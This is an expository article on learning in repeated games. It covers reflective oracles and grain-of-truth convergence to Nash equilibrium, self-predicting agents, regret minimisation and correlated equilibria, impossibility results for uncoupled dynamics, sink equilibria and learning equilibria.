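In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can query for answers they could not compute. The best-known oracle tells whether a program ever halts. It works only for programs that do not query it, and those that do require a stronger oracle. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that query the oracle itself. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, credits the idea to Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, who developed it from work by Paul Christiano.

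A query has three parts (T, x, p). T is a program that can toss coins and query the oracle, x is its input (in a game, the history so far), and p is a fraction between 0 and 1. The query asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. Let P_T(1 | x) and P_T(0 | x) be the probabilities that T outputs 1 and 0 when it runs with the oracle O, and let O(T, x, p) be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The oracle is reflective if, for every query,

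P_T(1 | x) > p implies O(T, x, p) = 1, and

P_T(0 | x) > 1 − p implies O(T, x, p) = 0.

If T always halts, the oracle must answer correctly except when P_T(1 | x) is exactly p, when it may answer yes with any probability. The oracle has more freedom if T sometimes runs forever. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must then answer yes for p below 0.3 and no for p above 0.5, but it may answer anything in between. Its answers can assign the missing 0.2 to the two outputs, so that every program yields a proper probability distribution.

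Randomising at the threshold avoids the diagonal argument, which normally shows that no device can predict the programs that consult it. Let D be a program that queries the oracle on whether D outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, D outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a is below 1/2, D outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should have answered yes for certain. If a is above 1/2, it should have answered no for certain. Only a = 1/2 is consistent, because D then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case where the oracle may randomise its answer.

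An oracle has to be consistent for infinitely many queries at once, and a fixed-point theorem shows that this is possible. Any table O that lists a probability of yes for every query determines the output probabilities of all the programs when they run with O. These probabilities determine which answers the definition permits for each query: only yes, only no, or yes with any probability. Each table O therefore has a set F(O) of permissible tables, and a reflective oracle is a table that belongs to its own set, O ∈ F(O). The sets F(O) are nonempty and convex, and they vary with O in a way that preserves limits, so the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists. John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in the same way to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium.

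In matching pennies, a player who knows the other's program can find a best response with one query. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and the matcher's program M and the mismatcher's program N output 1 for heads. If N shows heads with probability n, the matcher wins with probability n by showing heads and 1 − n by showing tails. M can therefore submit the query (N, x, 1/2) and show heads if the answer is yes. If n is 0.6, for example, the answer is certain to be yes, so M shows heads. N submits the query (M, x, 1/2) and shows tails if the answer is yes.

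Each program now depends on the other without having to run it. If n were above 1/2, M would show heads for certain, so the oracle would answer yes to N's query and N would show tails for certain, which makes n equal to 0. If n were below 1/2, M would show tails for certain and N would show heads, which makes n equal to 1. So n must be 1/2, and the same reasoning gives 1/2 for M. The oracle answers both queries by tossing a fair coin, and the players are in a Nash equilibrium although neither program tosses a coin of its own.

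### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein fix one reflective oracle and take as hypotheses all the environments that a program with access to it can generate. This class includes every computable environment. It is also countable, so a prior can give every member a positive probability, for instance one that halves with each extra bit in the program's shortest description.

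Leike and colleagues prove that the Bayesian mixture over the class is itself in the class, so a program with the oracle can compute the player's forecasts. They also prove that such a program can carry out an optimal policy for any environment in the class. The program estimates the value of each action by looking ahead a finite number of rounds, since discounting makes the rest negligible. Estimates can never establish that two actions are exactly equally good, however precise they are. The program therefore constructs a second program that outputs 1 with probability

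(V(heads) − V(tails) + 1)/2,

where V is the value of an action on a scale from 0 to 1, and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. If one action is better, the answer identifies it. If they are equally good, any answer will do.

The class therefore contains best responses to beliefs over the class, and players who use them have a grain of truth about each other. A Bayesian always has some deterministic best response, but programs with the oracle typically cannot carry it out. The policies they can carry out use the oracle to break ties between actions, which is how Bayesian players end up randomising.

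If the players know the game, the Kalai–Lehrer theorem then guarantees that play eventually stays close to an ε-Nash equilibrium. Leike and colleagues stated this in 2016 without a full proof. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) proves it for repeated games in which payoffs are computable and everyone sees every action. The paper also corrects the earlier claim that the players must know the others are Bayesian.

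Leike shows that the only exact equilibrium in matching pennies is for both players to toss fair coins in every round. Players who care almost only about the current round will therefore end up tossing nearly fair coins. The theorem requires less of patient players. A single round has a weight of only 1 − γ in the total payoff, so an ε-Nash equilibrium allows an occasional move that the opponent could have predicted.

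Nachbar's theorem does not rule this out, because the class fails one part of his diversity condition. That part requires that for every randomised policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that takes only actions the randomised one might take. Wyeth and colleagues give a counterexample that uses a list of all programs, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. In round t, their randomised policy queries the oracle about what T_t would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class appears somewhere on the list. If it is T_t, then in round t it takes an action to which the randomised policy gives probability 0.

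Wyeth and colleagues' reply to Foster and Young is weaker. Foster and Young add random amounts to the payoffs, which almost never leaves a player indifferent. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their countable class does not allow for arbitrary real payoffs, and that the oracle can influence the players' forecasts enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. This explains why the theorems do not contradict each other. But Foster and Young draw the random amounts from a continuous density, under which any countable set has probability 0, so the players converge only in cases that Foster and Young's theorem treats as exceptional.

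### Players who do not know the game

Leike and colleagues also consider players who do not know what game they are in, or even that other players exist. Each player sees only its own actions, observations and rewards. The game may consist of repeated rounds, or it may be a single infinitely long game that never returns to the same situation.

A grain of truth does not guarantee that players here learn to play best responses. In a counterexample from Leike and colleagues, the matcher repeats the cycle heads, heads, tails, while the mismatcher always shows heads. The matcher wins two rounds in three. It could win every round by always showing heads, and the mismatcher could win every round by showing the opposite of the matcher's cycle. But each player's prior is what Leike and colleagues call dogmatic: it gives a very high probability to environments in which any departure from the player's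 current policy leads to a reward of 0 forever. Because the current policy keeps yielding some reward, neither player ever departs from it, so neither learns that departing would not end its rewards.

Both players correctly forecast what will happen if they keep playing as they are, but they never reach an equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer's way of handling false beliefs about untried moves fails here, because it works only if the others could actually react as the player expects. In matching pennies no opponent can hold a player to 0 forever, since tossing a fair coin wins half the rounds on average. Leike notes that the counterexample therefore depends on hypotheses under which the game is not matching pennies.

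Players can escape this trap if they explore enough. A policy π is asymptotically optimal in mean if, for every environment μ in the class,

E[V*_μ(h_t) − V^π_μ(h_t)] → 0 as t grows,

where h_t is the history up to round t, V^π_μ is the expected discounted reward from then on under π, and V*_μ is the most that any policy could expect from then on. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use policies of this kind that programs with the oracle can carry out, the probability that each player is giving an ε-best response approaches 1, for every ε > 0. The proof is short. From one player's point of view, the game and the other players together form an environment in the class, so the guarantee for a single learner applies to each of them.

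Thompson sampling has this property. The learner draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Each stretch lasts until only a small share of the discount weight remains. For γ = 0.99 and a share of one tenth, that takes 230 rounds. The share shrinks over time, so the stretches become longer. A Thompson sampler with a dogmatic prior would occasionally draw a hypothesis without the threat, try something else and learn from the result. To make the sampling computable with the oracle, Wyeth and colleagues require that the prior's weights add up to 1 and that a program can approximate them to any desired accuracy.

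However, asymptotic optimality compares the learner only with the best it can still do from its present position. Suppose a Thompson sampler in the prisoner's dilemma defects once, and its partner then defects forever. Permanent defection is now the learner's best response, so a learner that keeps defecting is asymptotically optimal even though it has lost the chance to cooperate. Leike also shows that Thompson sampling's regret per round vanishes relative to the optimal policy for the true environment, but only if the learner can recover from its mistakes, which it cannot do with a partner who never forgives.

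### Agents that predict themselves

The same construction allows an agent to be uncertain about its own future behaviour. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learner, plans by considering every possible sequence of future actions. Self-AIXI, a later variant, instead holds beliefs about its own policy. It picks the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will then act as it predicts. Its predictions about itself can become reliable if its actual policy is among those it considers possible. The original analysis of Self-AIXI assumed this condition without constructing a class of policies that satisfies it. Wyeth and colleagues show that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class.

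Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself apart from its beliefs about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues combine them. Their embedded agents have hypotheses about whole universes, and each universe λ gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as for its observations. When the agent takes action a after history h, the weight of λ changes to

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h)/ρ(a | h),

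where ρ is the agent's overall forecast. The agent's own choice is therefore evidence about which universe it is in, and so about what other agents will do.

This can reverse the choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent gives probability c to a universe in which its partner always makes the same choice as it does, and probability 1 − c to one in which its partner tosses a fair coin. In both universes the agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If the agent cooperates, its partner also cooperates with probability (1 + c)/2, and the agent's expected reward is 1 + c. If the agent defects, its partner cooperates with probability (1 − c)/2, and the agent's expected reward is 2 − c. Cooperation is better whenever c exceeds 1/2.

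Choosing by such conditional probabilities is called evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory treats the agent's choice as an outside intervention that gives no evidence about the partner, so it recommends defection for every value of c. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential approach because it gives agents new ways to cooperate, and because current AI models also predict actions and observations by conditional probabilities. They argue that agents will often have reason to believe they are similar. A prior that favours short descriptions gives extra weight to universes with similar agents, since describing two copies of a program takes fewer bits than describing two unrelated programs.

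Embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each policy is approximately a best response to the player's own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. This need not be a Nash equilibrium, and can include mutual cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma between copies of the same agent. It is also weaker than Nash equilibrium in one respect, because an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes may remain false. Under additional conditions, play approaches an embedded equilibrium, in which the believed correlations match the real ones. Meulemans and colleagues provide the grain of truth by extending reflective oracles to universes. They also prove the existence of an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can predict programs that themselves use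 it.

### One oracle for everyone

The convergence results for reflective oracles assume that all players query the same one, but different reflective oracles can disagree. In the stag hunt, suppose each hunter's program queries an oracle about whether the other's program hunts stag with probability greater than 3/4, and hunts stag if the answer is yes. An oracle can consistently answer yes to both queries, no to both, or yes with probability 3/4 to each. These answers produce the game's three equilibria. If one hunter's oracle answers yes and the other's answers no, the first hunts stag alone and earns 0.

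A learner could correct this mistake, because every oracle's class contains all computable policies, including "always hunt rabbit". Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether the classes share any other policies. If they do not, the learner's hypotheses may exclude a player whose policy really depends on a different oracle, in which case the learner's beliefs again lack a grain of truth.

Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that a shared oracle is hard to justify as an assumption about people, but suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. A self-predicting agent can naturally use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment. Its predictions should still converge if the environment uses no oracle, as long as the environment belongs to the class. These replies do not justify the assumption for strangers who have nothing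 in common before they meet. In the stag hunt above, a shared oracle fixes the equilibrium before either hunter has seen the other move.

### Computation, time and the choice of equilibrium

The fixed-point proof doesn't show how to calculate an oracle's answers, but Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to each answer. The program builds tables of answer probabilities for the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2^−k. It tests each table by running the programs in those queries for k steps, then extends a table that passes and backtracks when no extension passes. Every entry converges, but nobody can tell when it is close to its final value.

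This is far from a practical algorithm. For ten queries there are 1,025¹⁰ possible tables, or about 10³⁰. Leike and colleagues describe their solution as purely theoretical, though they hope that approximating it will lead to practical methods. A robust learner does not need such an oracle because it does not describe what it cannot compute about the other players.

The theorems also do not bound how long convergence takes. For two Bayesian players in a known game, the bound from the previous section limits only the total forecasting error. If the shortest description of the opponent's policy has 1,000 bits and the prior gives it probability 2^−1000, the expected errors add up to at most 693, but they can be spread over any number of rounds. The results for Thompson sampling in unknown games give no rate. Slow convergence matters because the players discount the future. With γ = 0.99, everything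 after the first 1,000 rounds carries less than 0.01 per cent of the weight in the total payoff, so players who converge later than that may have earned almost any total the game allows. The open problem concerns payoffs as γ approaches 1, and a theorem about late play at a fixed γ does not determine them unless learning time grows more slowly than the players' patience.

Even where convergence is quick, the theorems do not determine which equilibrium the players reach. Two players of the prisoner's dilemma who consider only the policies g_t may cooperate forever or defect forever, depending on their priors. Both outcomes remain possible with the larger class, and nothing in the definition of a reflective oracle favours mutual cooperation, which is better for both players.

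## Regret minimisation: learning in games without a model of the others

A Bayesian player, with or without an oracle, needs hypotheses that include what the others do, but a player can also learn without hypotheses. After each round, it works out what each of its actions would have earned against the moves the others made, and it shifts towards the actions that would have done well. Its guarantee compares its total reward with what it could, in hindsight, have earned by choosing differently. The guarantee holds whatever the others do, so it requires no grain of truth.

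### External regret and multiplicative weights

External regret compares a player's total reward over T rounds with that of the best single action in hindsight:

R_ext(T) = max over a of Σₜ [r(a, b(t)) − r(a(t), b(t))],

where a(t) is the player's action in round t and b(t) stands for the actions of the others. An algorithm has vanishing external regret if R_ext(T)/T falls to 0 or below as T grows, against every opponent. No deterministic algorithm can do this. In matching pennies, an opponent who can calculate the algorithm's next move wins every round, so the algorithm earns −T, while one of the two sides would have earned at least 0 if played throughout.

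The multiplicative weights algorithm starts by giving every action a weight of 1. In each round, it chooses an action at random, with probability proportional to the action's weight. It then multiplies the weight of every action by e^(ηr), where r is what that action earned or would have earned in the round, and η is a learning rate.

Suppose a hunter in the stag hunt sets η = ln 2, so that an action's weight doubles with every point. Its partner hunts stag, then rabbit, then stag.

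| Round | Weight of stag | Weight of rabbit | Chance of choosing stag | Partner's move | Hunter's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | stag | 3.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 2/3 | rabbit | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 64 | 1/5 | stag | 3.2 |
| 4 | 256 | 512 | 1/3 | | |

Over the three rounds, the hunter's expected total payoff is 7.7. Always hunting stag would have earned 8 and always hunting rabbit 9, so its external regret is 9 − 7.7 = 1.3.

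A short calculation bounds the regret over any number of rounds. Let there be K actions with rewards between 0 and 1, and let W be the sum of the weights. If the player's expected reward in a round is g, then W grows in that round by a factor of at most e^(ηg + η²/8), by an inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding. After T rounds, W is therefore at most K·e^(ηG + η²T/8), where G is the player's total expected reward. But W is at least the weight of the best action, which is e^(ηG*) if that action would have earned G*. Taking logarithms gives

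G* − G ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

With η = √(8 ln K / T), the right-hand side equals √(T ln K / 2). For two actions and 10,000 rounds this is 59, or about 0.006 per round. (In the stag hunt, where rewards go up to 4, the bound is four times as large.)

An algorithm with vanishing external regret also earns at least the maximin payoff in the long run, because whatever the frequencies of the others' moves, some fixed action earns at least that much. A Bayesian hunter who considers only the probabilities 0.8 and 0.9 earns 0 forever with a partner who always takes rabbit. With the same partner, multiplicative weights would soon earn nearly 3 per round.

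### Swap regret

A player can do as well as it would have by always playing any single action and still make a systematic mistake. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors always choose the same sign as each other, and choose each sign in a third of the rounds. Every round is a tie. Sticking to any one sign would have won a player a third of the rounds and lost it a third, so neither player has any external regret. But if one of them had chosen paper whenever it chose rock, scissors whenever it chose paper, and rock whenever it chose scissors, it would have won every round.

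Swap regret measures this kind of loss. It compares the player's reward with what it would have earned under the best rule φ for replacing each of its actions by another:

R_swap(T) = max over φ of Σₜ [r(φ(a(t)), b(t)) − r(a(t), b(t))].

Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because φ may replace every action by the same one. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published the first algorithms with vanishing swap regret in 1997. In a later construction by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour, the player runs a separate copy of an algorithm like multiplicative weights for each action. The copy for rock learns what would have been the best choice in the rounds when the player chose rock. The player then picks probabilities that stay the same when each copy redistributes its own action's probability.

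### From vanishing regret to correlated equilibrium

When all players use such algorithms, their guarantees restrict what they can do together. Let z_T(a) be the fraction of the first T rounds in which the players chose the combination of actions a. Player i's external regret per round, compared with always choosing a′, is

Σₐ z_T(a) · [rᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(a)].

If every player's external regret vanishes, then for any limit z of these frequencies, this sum is at most 0 for every player i and every action a′. Such a z is by definition a coarse correlated equilibrium. If every player's swap regret also vanishes, the inequality still holds with φ(aᵢ) in place of a′ for every replacement rule φ, so z is a correlated equilibrium.

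Robert Aumann, who introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974, described it with a mediator who draws a combination of actions from z and tells each player only its own part. The distribution z is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying after hearing its part, and a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by committing to a fixed action before hearing anything. The ties in rock-paper-scissors form a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one, because a player told to choose rock would win by switching to paper. A Nash equilibrium of the stage game is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent. In the stag hunt, two hunters who both hunt stag in even rounds and rabbit in odd ones also produce a correlated equilibrium, with a payoff of 3.5 each.

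Solving the open problem about robust learners would require a theorem of this type. The derivation works here because external and swap regret depend only on the moves the players actually made. A robust learner's guarantee depends instead on the worst-case value of a true hypothesis. That hypothesis may describe how the others would have reacted to different moves, and the frequencies of play do not contain that information.

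The restriction may also be weak. In the stag hunt, it allows every payoff from 3 to 4 per hunter, and the frequencies may keep changing without converging to any one permitted distribution. It is much stronger in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection always earns one point more than cooperation. A player's regret for not always defecting therefore equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated. If both players' average regret per round approaches zero, they both defect in almost every round and earn about 1 each per round.

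### What a player needs to know to reach Nash equilibrium

A better learning rule might lead all the way to Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that a large class of rules contains none that always does. They consider uncoupled learners, whose rules do not depend on the other players' reward functions. Their theorem covers rules of the form

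dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; rᵢ),

where x lists every player's current mixed strategy (its probabilities for its actions). Time is continuous, nothing is random, Fᵢ is smooth, and players react only to the present x. The theorem also requires small disturbances at the equilibrium to die out exponentially. No uncoupled rule of this form reaches equilibrium in all games, even among games that have only one.

One of their two proofs uses a three-player game by James Jordan. Each player has two actions and wants to choose a different action from the next player in a circle. In the only equilibrium, all three choose at random with probability 1/2. Suppose that some uncoupled rule always converged to equilibrium. A slight change to player 3's rewards moves the equilibrium to (y, 1/2, 1/2), because player 3 is now indifferent only if player 1 chooses its first action with probability y. Player 1's strategy must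 stay fixed at this new equilibrium. Player 1's rule does not depend on player 3's rewards, so player 1's strategy also stays fixed at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in the original game, for every y near 1/2.

Therefore, if player 1 moves slightly away from 1/2 while the others don't move, nothing pulls it back, so ∂F₁/∂x₁ = 0 at the equilibrium. The same holds for the other two players. The matrix of partial derivatives ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ therefore has only zeros on its diagonal, and its eigenvalues sum to 0. This means they can't all have negative real parts, which they would need for disturbances to die out.

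The limit in this theorem comes from missing information. In a mixed equilibrium, a player's probabilities must make another player indifferent, and an uncoupled player doesn't know which probabilities do that. The limit does not apply to correlated equilibria, which uncoupled players can reach. Hart and Mas-Colell half-seriously propose a conservation law that requires coordination in either the equilibrium concept or the learning process. Robust learners who know only their own rewards are also uncoupled, but the theorem does not cover them because their policies depend on the whole history of play.

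### Randomised search with memory

Players who randomise and remember the past can escape the theorem. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006), players move in separate rounds and see all actions. If they can recall only the last round, no uncoupled rule that stays the same over time guarantees convergence to a pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) in every game that has one. If they can recall two rounds, a simple rule is enough:

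- if everyone has just repeated the previous round's actions, and a player's own action is a best response to the others, that player repeats it again;
- otherwise, the player chooses an action at random.

Once the players have played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they keep playing it forever. From any other situation, they have some chance of reaching one within three rounds, so they eventually do.

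In the stag hunt, this takes ten rounds on average. By symmetry, the hunters are as likely to end up hunting rabbits as stags. The search takes much longer in larger games. If ten players have two actions each and the game has one pure equilibrium, they need about a million rounds, because all ten must play the equilibrium combination twice in a row by chance.

For games that may have only mixed equilibria, Hart and Mas-Colell let the players search for repeated blocks of rounds and test whether the frequencies in a block form an approximate equilibrium. Recalling a fixed number of rounds is enough for the long-run frequencies to converge to an approximate equilibrium, but not for the probabilities that players use in each round to converge. Randomising players will eventually produce any given sequence of moves, and a player with fixed recall always responds to that sequence in the same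 way. If each player can instead choose what to store in a finite memory, it can record which probabilities passed the test and keep using them.

Foster and Young's hypothesis-testing players, from *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, are also uncoupled, but they repeatedly move away from near-equilibrium play and return to it. *Regret Testing* presents a family of rules for players who see neither the opponent's rewards nor its actions. In any finite two-player game, the round-by-round behaviour of players using these rules comes arbitrarily close to that of a Nash equilibrium.

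These results show that a lack of information about the others' rewards does not by itself prevent players from reaching equilibrium. But Hart and Mas-Colell's procedures depend on players being free to experiment. If players in Jordan's game are not allowed to choose the action that is currently worst for them, they fail to converge to its equilibrium. A learner that cares about its reward while it is learning has reason to avoid such actions.

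### Computation and topology

A Nash equilibrium is hard to compute, even for players who know every reward function. Finding one in a two-player game is PPAD-complete, as Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues recount in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023). PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, which can be found by following a path to its end through an exponentially large graph. A fast method for finding Nash equilibria would solve every problem in the class quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Learning does not avoid this limit, because if players following easily computed rules reached a Nash equilibrium within a modest number of rounds in every game, a computer could find one quickly by simulating them. Correlated equilibria are much easier to compute, and players with vanishing swap regret approximate them in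 a modest number of rounds.

Computational hardness alone would still allow players to reach equilibrium slowly. Milionis and colleagues proved that, for a certain class of learning rules, there are games in which players cannot always reach equilibrium, even if each player's rule depends on everyone's rewards. Under these rules, the players' next mixed strategies are a deterministic, continuous function of their current ones, and every Nash equilibrium is a fixed point. Convergence here means that some continuous quantity V decreases along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria.

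The proof uses a two-player game in which each player has three actions and the equilibria form a closed loop. If every path led into the loop in the required sense, the space of all mixed strategies would have to share certain topological properties with a thin band around the loop. This is impossible because the band has a hole in the middle and the space has none.

Randomly drawn rewards produce such a game with probability 0. Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that does converge in all nondegenerate games, but it picks one equilibrium in advance and moves everyone straight towards it, so someone must first solve the PPAD-complete problem of finding an equilibrium. They also found a family of games, which random rewards produce with positive probability, in which players fail to converge even to approximate equilibria. This result needs the stronger assumption that players stay put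 at every approximate equilibrium. The impossibility results apply only to deterministic motion, so they don't cover the random searches of Hart and Mas-Colell and of Foster and Young.

### Sink equilibria

Since learners do not in general reach Nash equilibrium, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, proposed taking the long-run behaviour of the learning process as the solution of a game. Later work tries to infer this behaviour from the game's preference graph, whose nodes are combinations of actions. An arrow joins two combinations if only one player's action differs between them, and it points to the one that this player prefers. A sink equilibrium is a set of combinations in which each can be reached from every other by following arrows, and which no arrow leaves.

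*What preferences can* (2026) gives examples of these graphs. In the prisoner's dilemma, all paths lead to mutual defection, which is the only sink equilibrium. In a coordination game like the stag hunt, each of the two pure equilibria is a sink equilibrium. In matching pennies, the loser of each round always wants to switch, so the arrows run in a circle through all four combinations, and the whole circle is the sink equilibrium.

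The learning rule in most of this work is the replicator dynamic, the limit of multiplicative weights when the learning rate is very small. The probability xₛ of an action s changes at the rate

dxₛ/dt = xₛ · (reward of s − average reward).

An attractor is a minimal set that draws in all play starting close enough to it. Oliver Biggar and Iman Shames showed that every attractor of the replicator contains at least one sink equilibrium, so a game has only finitely many attractors. They conjectured that each attractor contains exactly one sink equilibrium and that every sink equilibrium lies in an attractor. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disproved this conjecture with counterexamples in two-player and three-player games.

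Biggar and Papadimitriou's counterexamples rely on what they call a local source, a point in a sink equilibrium from which several players could each gain by switching to an action outside the equilibrium. If the players switch one at a time, the arrows lead back into the sink equilibrium. But the replicator changes everyone's probabilities at once, so play can leave and end up in a different sink equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou also found a quickly checkable condition on pairs of actions under which the sink equilibria of a two-player game are exactly where the attractors lie. Zero-sum games satisfy this condition.

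In a game that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1964, two players each choose one of three actions arranged in a circle. One earns 1 by matching the other, who earns 1 by being one step ahead, and all other rewards are 0. The sink equilibrium is a cycle of six combinations, and play that starts near it keeps going around. At each combination on the cycle, one of the players earns 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose uniformly at random, and a third of the time neither earns anything. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) proves that every sink equilibrium that is a simple cycle is an attractor, whatever the size of the rewards along it.

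These results also concern dynamics. Nobody has a complete description of where play ends up in general games, even for this well-studied rule, whose players react only to the present. Robust learners, whose policies can depend on the whole history, are unlikely to be easier to analyse.

### Opponents who react

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player with vanishing external regret must defect in almost every round, even against an opponent with whom cooperating would earn more. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat for 100 rounds. A player who always cooperates earns 200. The opponent then cooperates in every round, and always defecting against those same moves would have earned 300, so the player's external regret is 100. A player who always defects earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, or 102 in total. It could not have done better against the opponent's actual moves,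 so its external regret and swap regret are both 0.

External regret favours the worse policy because it takes the opponent's moves as given, when a tit-for-tat player would have answered defection with defection. Policy regret, a term that Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari introduced in 2012, lets the opponent react. For a player with policy π, an opponent with policy σ and a set Π of alternatives, it is

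R_pol(T) = max over π′ in Π of [U_T(π′, σ) − U_T(π, σ)],

where U_T is the player's total expected reward over T rounds when the two policies actually play each other. If Π contains permanent cooperation and permanent defection, the figures are:

| Policy against tit-for-tat | Reward over 100 rounds | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Always defect | 102 | 0 | 98 |

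No algorithm can make policy regret vanish against every opponent. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, describe two opponents whose behaviour depends only on the player's first move. One cooperates forever if that move is cooperation and defects forever if it is defection. The other does the reverse. If the player makes the right first move and always defects afterwards, it earns about 3 per round against either opponent. If it makes the wrong first move, it can earn only about 1. The player cannot tell in advance which opponent it faces. Choosing the first move by a coin toss loses about 1 per round on average against either opponent, compared with the right first move, and any other way of choosing does worse against one of them.

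The guarantee becomes possible if the opponent reacts only to the last few rounds. The player can then follow one policy for a long block of rounds, try another in the next block, and compare the results. Against tit-for-tat, a long block of cooperation earns close to 2 per round and a long block of defection close to 1. But such a player reacts to the results of all earlier blocks, not just the last few rounds, so when two of them meet, neither one's guarantee covers the other. Bayesian players have the same difficulty with their priors, but here it comes from a condition on the opponent's memory.

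### Learning algorithms as strategies

A learning algorithm is a policy for the repeated game, so one can ask whether a player would gain by switching to another. Brafman and Tennenholtz call a pair of algorithms (π, ρ) a learning equilibrium if, in every stage game, neither player can raise its long-run average reward by switching while the other keeps its algorithm. The players start without knowing the stage game. The equilibrium is efficient if, within a number of rounds polynomial in the number of actions and the required precision, both players earn nearly as much as in some Nash equilibrium of the stage game and a player who deviates gains almost nothing.

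Brafman and Tennenholtz constructed such a pair for players who see each other's actions and rewards. The players first try every combination of actions in a fixed order. In the stag hunt this takes four rounds, in which one player chooses stag, stag, rabbit, rabbit and the other stag, rabbit, stag, rabbit. Both then know the game, compute one of its equilibria by a shared rule and keep playing it. If one player deviates, the other plays to keep the deviator's reward low. It at first assumes that combinations it has not yet seen give the deviator nothing, and corrects this as it observes the real rewards.

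The construction is efficient only in the number of rounds, since computing the equilibrium may take exponentially long. The players must also share a schedule and a rule for selecting an equilibrium before they meet, much as the players with reflective oracles must share an oracle.

When players don't know each other's rewards, no pair of learning algorithms can be an efficient learning equilibrium for all games. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove this with two games in which player 1 has the same rewards. The only equilibrium of the first game gives the players 1 and 500, and the only equilibrium of the second gives them 6 and 9. Player 1 can tell the games apart only by what player 2 does, so in the second game player 2 can act as it would in the first. Player 1 then responds as the algorithm requires in the first game, and player 2 earns 10 instead of 9. The result also applies to the open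 problem about robust learners, where players see actions but don't know each other's rewards, and it holds whether or not the algorithms are robust.

The stage-game equilibrium that the players compute may be inefficient. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it is mutual defection. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore also construct algorithms that lead players to the combination of actions with the highest total reward. The players may pay each other so that neither ends up with less than its maximin payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma this combination is mutual cooperation, which needs no payments. These algorithms also require players to see each other's rewards.

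A learning equilibrium may rely on threats that do harm when a player makes a mistake. *Robust Learning Equilibrium*, by Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, gives an example in which two players alternate between rewards of 1 and 5, for an average of 3. If either sees anything unexpected, it switches forever to an action that gives both players 0. This is a learning equilibrium, but a single mistake in the first round leaves both with 0 from then on, and in one of the two possible games a player could then do better by abandoning the algorithm. In a robust learning equilibrium, the algorithms remain a learning equilibrium after any finite number of rounds in which players deviated from them. ("Robust" here refers to mistakes, not imprecise beliefs.) The paper proves that a family of bidding algorithms has this property in repeated first-price auctions, even though bidders see only the winning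 bid and how many people made it.

Learning equilibrium assumes that the other player keeps to its algorithm in the equilibrium pair. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) studies a learner who commits to an algorithm without knowing what the opponent wants. The opponent knows the algorithm and plans the best response to it over the entire game. This hurts learners who use multiplicative weights. An opponent can play one action for the first half of the game and then switch, and the learner will keep responding to the old action until its accumulated payoffs favour a different response. In some repeated auctions, a seller can use this delay to take everything that the buyer would have gained. Vanishing swap regret prevents such manipulation.

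One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if the learner does at least as well with it against every possible opponent, and better by a fixed amount per round against some opponent. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that other algorithms dominate multiplicative weights in large classes of games, but that no algorithm dominates one with vanishing swap regret. Their proof represents each algorithm by its menu, the set of all long-run frequencies of play that an opponent could bring about against it. All algorithms with vanishing swap regret have the same menu, so a far-sighted opponent can do equally well against any of them.

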